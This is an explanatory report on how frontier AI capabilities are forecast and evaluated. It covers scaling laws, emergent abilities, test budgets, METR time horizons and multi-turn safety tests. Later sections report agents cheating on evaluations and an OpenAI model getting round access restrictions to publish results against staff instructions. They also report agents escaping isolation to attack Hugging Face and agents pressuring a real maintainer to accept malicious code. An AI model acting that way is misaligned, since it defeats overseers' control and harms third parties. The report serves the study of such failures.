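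This problem is harder to fix than a missed deadline. To set a sixfold buffer, a developer has to know that a model with a certain score will become dangerous after about six times more effective compute, and not after twice as much. Without that knowledge, the developer can say how often it tests but not how much further it can safely scale the model. The estimate is easier if capabilities improve smoothly, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models.

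Anthropic's policy now relies less on preset numbers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy requires Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models at the time of publication, and it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. The response to a worrying result has also become less automatic. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training after a triggered test unless the next level's safeguards were ready. A clarification from April 2026 says only that the company remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it.

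Testing schedules remain common elsewhere. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the twelve published policies it compared, including the second version of OpenAI's framework and the third version of Google DeepMind's. Policies typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI now ties its required safety reviews to decisions instead of an amount of growth, so the reviews don't limit how far a model can develop between decisions.

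Developers can also preserve a buffer by delaying work on the model until the tests are done. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards first.

### The tested checkpoint and the finished model

Buffers also have to cover the difference between the checkpoint that testers receive and the model that people eventually use. This difference can look small when measured in computation. If a developer saves the checkpoint after 80% of a run's computation, the finished model has had only 1.25 times as much, which is well within a sixfold buffer.

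Anthropic's 2023 policy gives two reasons why the checkpoint may still be much weaker. A model's abilities may not grow in proportion to computation during a run, and the checkpoint may not yet have had the later stages of fine-tuning, some of which are slow or expensive. The second reason probably matters more now than in 2023. If *METR Time Horizons* is right that the growth of RL explains much of the recent acceleration, a checkpoint from before RL lacks the training that has lately contributed most.

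Anthropic addressed this by fine-tuning the checkpoint before testing it. Its policy also counted a model as having a dangerous ability if anyone could bring that ability out for less than 1% of the original training cost. This standard is sensible for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, but less suited to predicting what the finished model could do, because a long RL run can cost far more than 1%. Anthropic said it might move to full fine-tuning of checkpoints at higher levels of danger, which would narrow the gap between the tested checkpoint and the finished model but make each test slower.

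Capability evaluations can work better on a checkpoint from before safety training, because the model does not yet refuse tasks it can do. Anthropic's policy applied the stricter safeguards if a model was dangerous at any stage of training, even if later training taught it to refuse, because others could easily remove the refusals.

Evaluators have to wait for the finished product to test its safeguards. Alignment results from a checkpoint are hard to apply to the final model because later training can remove a bad tendency or create one. Evaluators therefore don't know whether those results overstate or understate the problem.

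In 2025, OpenAI gave an assurance that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. That assurance is incomplete unless OpenAI specifies in what respect they were nearly identical. Two versions with almost the same benchmark scores could still differ in how often jailbreaks succeed against them. Outsiders would need to know how much training remained when the tests took place, what kind of training it was, and which tests OpenAI repeated at the end.

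## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

Testing a checkpoint gives evidence about the model itself, but before a training run begins, a developer has nothing to test and has to predict the new model from smaller ones. OpenAI was in this position before its large RL run in August 2026. Researchers have a good method for forecasting how well a larger model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do.

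### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about e^−2, or 14%.

Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computation on training, and researchers call the curve a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses the form

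L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the training computation and b is negative. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much computation the developer spends, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates a, b and c from small runs and then puts the large run's computation into the formula.

Suppose that three runs using 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 3.500, 3.089 and 2.762. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.411 and the second by 0.327, about four-fifths as much. The curve loss = aC^b + c, where C is the units of computation, fits these results with a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1.5. For a run of 1,000,000 units, 10,000 times the largest of the three, it predicts a loss of 2 × 0.251 + 1.5, or 2.00.

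Small errors matter in such a forecast. If the developer rounds the three losses to two decimal places and fits the curve again, c falls to 1.40 and the forecast falls from 2.00 to 1.97. On the original curve, lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.97 would take about twice as much computation.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, using smaller training runs with no more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate. But this is a single success reported by the company that made the forecast, so we can't tell from it how often such forecasts work.

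Small runs can mislead if the developer tunes them badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and checked them on models with up to 268 million. They first had to find good hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need this much searching because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

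The well-tuned laws held over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, Lourie and colleagues found that curves they fitted to separate samples of runs gave increasingly different predictions, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. OpenAI's forecast extended much further, perhaps because the company had designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales.

### From loss to ability

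An accurate loss forecast can still miss a dangerous ability, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Passages relevant to breaking into a browser make up a tiny share of that text, so a model could get much better at this task with hardly any effect on the average.

Measuring loss on the relevant questions only partly solves the problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For each question, they measured how closely the models' results tracked their training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer tracked computation closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when they measured that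 probability relative to the other options, and it fell further when they counted only whether the model chose correctly.

Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the correct option and 0.15 to the most likely wrong one, while a larger model assigns them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. Agent tasks involve many such choices in sequence, so they are unlikely to be easier to forecast.

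Loss is a better guide if the developer keeps the training data the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier research that found that models trained on the same data to equal loss have equal capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. However, developers often change the data between generations, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on tasks. Even with fixed data, someone must test a model at a given loss to learn which capabilities go with it. The next frontier model matters to a safety decision because its loss may be lower than any model's so far.

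### The dispute over emergent abilities

The most worrying possibility is that an ability appears suddenly, with no sign of it in smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, GPT-3's accuracy in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

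One of their cases shows that experts can misread a failure. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

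*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring method creates most of the sudden jumps in scores as models grow. If an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p^L. As p rises steadily, an all-or-nothing score therefore stays near zero and then climbs sharply. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

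They tested the explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, drew the broad conclusion from this work, in its subheading, that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable".

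Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a smooth measure existed for tasks researchers had already studied. Choosing the right measure before a new ability appears is harder, so their result doesn't establish that such abilities can be predicted. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of measure explained sudden jumps in accuracy. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even while accuracy was flat, but they could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise.

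Some harms are all-or-nothing. Somebody who completes 45 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network usually hasn't broken in. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing all 50 is that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Success rate per step | Average number of failed steps in 50 | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
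| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 is a modest, smooth improvement, but it makes completing the task more than 100 times as likely. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see almost none at 0.90 and might conclude that the model was far from dangerous.

The 2023 paper suggests measuring the success rate on each step as a remedy. A rise in that rate from 0.90 to 0.95 would be a useful early warning, since the model would still complete fewer than one task in twelve. But the developer would have to know which steps an attack requires and forecast the success rate very precisely. If it predicted 0.98 and the true rate was 0.99, it would expect the model to complete 36% of tasks instead of about 60%.

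The formula is also approximate, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge, because successes on different steps are not independent. If failures cluster in the same attempts, or the model corrects its mistakes, the model will finish more often than the table shows. If one step is much harder than the others, the model will finish less often for the same average success rate.

A third explanation is that the jumps are partly luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. They then tested the models on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with model size, but a researcher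 who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them. The team found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They reset the last layer of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times, with multiple-choice questions making up a tenth of the data. Some copies never learned to answer in the required format, while others at least matched random guessing. A model three times the size consistently matched or beat random guessing.

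These models are small, and resetting one layer is only a substitute for training from scratch. But if the same happens at the frontier, a single small run is weak evidence that an ability is absent, since another run of the same size might have learned it. A developer can afford to repeat small runs but generally not the large one, so the best available forecast would be a probability that the large model will have the ability.

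*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that some discontinuities persist under continuous measures. The dispute may not matter much for a safety decision. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that even a smooth curve can contain a jump of practical importance if performance rises from below a baseline to above it.

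### How often forecasts of ability succeed

Forecasts of benchmark scores have a mixed record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was noisy, or improved abruptly.

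Results on the same task can also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different setup (for example, a different number of answer choices). Some tasks may also look unpredictable only because a study covered too narrow a range of models, as happened with one benchmark in the second study. The 39% comes from one set of fairly small models, so it shouldn't be taken as the success rate of frontier developers.

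The best recent evidence in favour of forecasting comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Instead of predicting loss first and then accuracy, they predicted accuracy Q directly from computation:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counted as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were wrong by 2 percentage points on average. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

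That distance is slightly more than the sixfold buffer Anthropic adopted in 2023, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to base a buffer on better evidence. But Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed and excluded runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing as too noisy. The method therefore needs models that already show some of the ability. It can help a developer predict how quickly a weak hacking skill will improve, but not when a skill that every small model lacks will appear.

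Average results are also easier to predict than results on individual tasks. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its computation. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth. A danger that depends on one skill is more like an individual problem than an average.

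Because of such difficulties, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a developer who relies on forecasts should have to state and justify its assumptions, including that it has tracked every input that makes models more capable and that its forecasts are accurate. They want regulators to be able to stop development if the developer can't justify them. In 2024 they wrote that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues' results begin to provide one for ordinary benchmarks, but a developer would still need to show that its method works for the dangerous ability in question.

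### Estimating the best attainable score

For a safety decision, the most capable version that somebody can make from a model matters more than average performance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate something close to this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They ask what score developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining computation after post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, including RL.

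Their data cover about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves, released between 2022 and 2026. The six benchmarks cover following instructions, general reasoning, difficult mathematics, graduate-level science, multistep reasoning and broad knowledge. For each benchmark, they estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining computation fail to exceed. They use this boundary instead of the highest score because a single unusual model could distort a maximum. The boundary follows an S-shaped curve:

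q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining computation, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the curve above the floor, and β, which can't be negative, controls how steeply the curve rises. At 10^24 operations, the estimated boundary was 83% for following instructions, 54% for mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves stayed accurate by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next quarter. They did this three times, up to March 2025. If a curve stayed perfectly accurate, 98% of the new models would score at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. This is better than chance would give, but a two-point error can be significant. If only 96% of models score at or below the curve, 4% exceed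 it, which is twice the expected share.

Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Knowing a model's pretraining computation therefore helped, but by less than one might expect. Mathematics was the main exception, since newer models repeatedly exceeded the old boundary. Newly tested models released up to March 2026 also exceeded it, while the boundaries for the other benchmarks mostly held.

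Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared old and new models only within the range of computation that both groups covered. They tested whether an existing relationship lasts from one quarter to the next, which is useful to a regulator or deployer judging new models of familiar size. These checks don't show that anyone can predict a larger model.

They also made the boundary cheaper to estimate. Their method chooses which models to test to reduce the curve's average uncertainty, while spreading the tests across small and large amounts of computation. It assumes that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters. With about 20% of the full testing budget, they recovered almost the same boundaries, and on two benchmarks 5% was enough. The savings would matter even more for dangerous abilities, because those tests cost more than these automated benchmarks. A regulator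 could use the method to notice when new models start to exceed an old boundary, which Zhang and colleagues suggest could happen when developers find a new training technique. But the regulator would find out only after those models existed.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The moving boundary in mathematics suggests that any forecast based on pretraining computation can miss gains from RL. RL can make a model better at tasks without adding pretraining computation or improving its predictions of ordinary text.

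How much this matters depends on the ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models straight from pretraining were already close to the boundary on broad knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Forecasts based on pretraining computation should therefore work better for broad knowledge than for long tasks where developers can check and reward success, such as writing a working exploit.

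Over the period studied, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on difficult mathematics and from 15% to 52% on broad knowledge. Post-training probably explains much of why mathematics rose more, but it may not explain the whole gain in mathematics. The newer models may also have had more pretraining, since models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of data.

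RL also weakens rules that trigger tests after a fixed increase in effective compute. A developer that tracks effective compute through loss on unseen text, one of the measures Anthropic proposed, could miss most of what a long RL run adds. Trends by release date, such as METR's, include the effects of RL, but they describe the whole frontier rather than a particular training run.

A developer planning a large RL run needs a separate forecast for it. The natural approach is to apply the same RL method to several smaller models, or for several shorter periods, and measure how the dangerous ability grows with RL computation. OpenAI's smaller runs in August could have provided such evidence. The difficulties with loss and accuracy would still apply, and a curve fitted to one set of training tasks might not hold after the developer added new ones.

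### Whether tendencies carry over

Tendencies such as deceiving people or refusing dangerous requests are probably harder to extrapolate from smaller models than loss is. More pretraining normally lowers loss because pretraining directly optimises it. Greater size doesn't push refusal or honesty in any fixed direction, and developers can change which behaviour they reward from one model to the next.

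The scaling studies above mostly measured abilities, so they provide only indirect evidence. The closest to direct evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models answer questions truthfully. Its makers chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models of every size did no better than chance. The smaller models in DeepMind's Gopher family also failed to beat chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above it. Extrapolating from the smaller Gopher models would have missed this improvement. These scores aren't evidence about deception, since a model can give a false answer because it doesn't know the true one.

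The effect of training on behaviour can also reverse with model size. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture, so size alone didn't determine the result. A developer who tests a safety technique on a small model could reject one that would work on a larger model, or adopt one that wouldn't.

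The gaps between Sol and Astra on OpenAI's honeypot and jailbreak tests show how much tendencies can change between successive models. But they can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models may differ in many other ways, including their safety training.

Deception is also hard to predict because it takes some skill. A small model that never deceives its testers may have no tendency to deceive, or it may be too weak to succeed. In the second case, the larger model could behave very differently even with the same underlying tendency.

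## Tests that are shorter, cheaper and simpler than real use

Once a model exists, its developer no longer has to infer its abilities from smaller models. But evaluators still scale down the tests, because they can't give every task as much money, time and freedom as a real user or attacker might.

### How much computing a test allows

An AI agent uses tokens when it generates text, calls tools and reads the results. Evaluators usually stop an attempt after a fixed number of tokens or turns (a turn is one round of acting and reading the result). This keeps tests affordable and makes models easier to compare. Until recently the limit made little difference, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. Their success rates levelled off early, so a bigger budget mostly added expense.

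The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to test whether this was still true. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on frontier models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier steps so that a model could keep working once the full record was too long for it to read. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Older models also benefited from larger budgets, but less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

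AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At that rate, adding another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. An average attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI around $10, so an attempt at the larger limit might cost $250. A criminal group would pay that to break into one valuable target, but an evaluator who ran 100 tasks ten times each would spend $250,000.

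The relationship cannot continue indefinitely, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. AISI also ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the supporting software. It tested only cyber tasks, and notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software engineering. Small budgets have therefore been shown to be a problem in cyber tests, but are only suspected to be one elsewhere.

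Irregular proposes choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high with a tiny budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the low point. This makes sense for estimating what an attacker with many interchangeable targets would spend, but it can hide what a model is able to do. In the hypothetical example, a success takes 40 million tokens on average at the small budget and up to 167 million at the large one. The small budget has the lower cost per success, but the model succeeds in only 5% of attempts at that budget.

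Repeating short attempts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million, and if each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. But an average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, so repeating attempts wouldn't help. Models solved some tasks only after 10 million tokens, which suggests that some tasks need long attempts. Evaluators can at least plot the success rate against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a lower bound, but readers can recognise it as one only if the evaluator states the limit. Some organisations now do this, though AISI says the practice isn't yet consistent.

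### Where METR's tasks run out

A budget limits how long the model can work. The choice of tasks limits how difficult the work can be, and this now affects the best-known measure of AI progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

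To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. In its January 2026 update, METR doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31 out of 228, and just five take 16 hours or more. If a model would complete half of all possible tasks of that length, and had a 50% chance on each of these five, it would complete at most one or at least four of them 37.5% of the time, and so look much weaker or stronger than it is. Running each task several times reduces the luck within a task, but the result still depends on which five tasks are in the set. If a model completed all 228 tasks, the data would set no upper limit on h. METR therefore regards values above 16 hours as unreliable.

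The times people take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis posted online in November, reports that METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. Taking failed human attempts into account raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the slope.

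The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating beyond 16 hours requires assuming that longer tasks have no similar flat stretch, and five tasks are too few to check this.

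### Three values for one model

METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) from the same set of attempts. They differ only in how METR treated the model's cheating, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol completes the work as instructed. This gives the lowest estimate, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out. It understates Sol's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success is presumably too generous, because it treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing days of skilled work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the confidence interval for this estimate is very wide, reaching more than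 five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate has an interval from 5 to 40 hours, which extends well past the range that METR trusts.

With so few long tasks, cheating on a handful of them can determine the result. METR had to rely instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement is reasonable, but the most relevant test contributed little to it. A decision-maker who saw only the figure of 11.3 hours might have thought that METR had measured the model fairly precisely.

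Other models may cheat less and so be easier to measure. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran models through 25 scenarios to see how often they exploit gaps in an evaluation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch, gave rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The way METR counts cheating would probably matter little for GPT-6.2 Astra and a great deal for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so these rates may not carry over to METR's own tasks.

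### Work that a program can't grade

Longer tasks would fix only part of the problem. METR's tasks have had to be ones that a program can grade, and much real work can't be graded that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. For example, code can pass every test and still need a lot of repair before a colleague would accept it.

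METR addressed both limits in its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

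A benchmark of tidy tasks can therefore exaggerate what a model can do in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models handling far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. He adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

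Naam's argument is stronger for some risks than for others. Weak judgement on open-ended work is a real obstacle to models taking over AI research, and a time horizon from automatically graded tasks overstates how close that is. But someone breaking into a computer can easily tell whether it worked, and RL has improved models most where developers can check success automatically, so the benchmark may be a fairer guide to hacking than to research.

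### One prompt and a whole conversation

In a simple test of behaviour, a tester sends the model one harmful request and checks whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company notes that a claim that a model is safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

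The paper gives a romance scam as an example of what a single prompt can miss. According to Business Standard, a user says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the full conversation can reveal that he wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to the answers it gets, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The model under test fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

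Counting a conversation as failed if it contains any bad response can change a model's score substantially. A model that responds badly to 2% of messages scores 98% on a single-prompt test, but it would fail about 18% of ten-message conversations if its failures were independent. The real figure could be higher, because a user who gradually escalates makes later messages harder to handle than the first.

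In Anthropic's own tests about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk, and the older Opus 4.1 to 97.2%. In longer conversations, the figures were 86% and 56%. The single-request scores alone would have made both models look nearly perfect and the difference between them trivial. The longer conversations were probably also harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

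Single-prompt tests can overstate a model's vulnerability as well as understate it. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations. For eight of them, the attackers' success rates in the two settings differed by more than 15 percentage points, in both directions. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34% of the single-prompt attacks succeeded but only 8% of the longer ones did, the lowest rate of any model in that setting. Evaluators therefore have to run the longer test, because they can't correct a single-prompt score by a standard amount.

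Counting refusals can also be misleading. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on refusal rate but fail people who need support. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that declining to engage with someone in crisis "is, itself, a failure". It recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusals together.

### Long tasks

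An agent that works for hours has many more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff used the model under monitoring and saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI then paused access.

In one case, the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, so an evaluation that stopped after half an hour would have made this model look just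 as safe.

In another case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own, although together they amounted to something OpenAI would not have approved. OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so a model that follows instructions well at the start may follow them less closely later.

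OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of the real situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged the cases it missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the replays covered failures OpenAI already knew about, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure, which were the original problem.

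### Many agents and live systems

The July escape from OpenAI's cyber evaluation involved many agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

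A test with a single agent could have shown that a model was willing to leave its environment, but not how hundreds of agents would share discoveries and divide up the work. Nobody can calculate the group's behaviour from the average behaviour of its members either, because one agent's discovery can change what all the others do.

Evaluators at AISI saw something similar on a smaller scale later that month, while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. They ran seven models on the ranges 122 times in total. They had given the agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond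 the test and targeted real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left offers of help and reusable accounts for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

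Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs weren't independent. AISI says that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

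A fully simulated network could not have produced this result in the same form, because it has no real maintainers to deceive. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also found that misleading instructions in some runs led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond their limits. The instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed.

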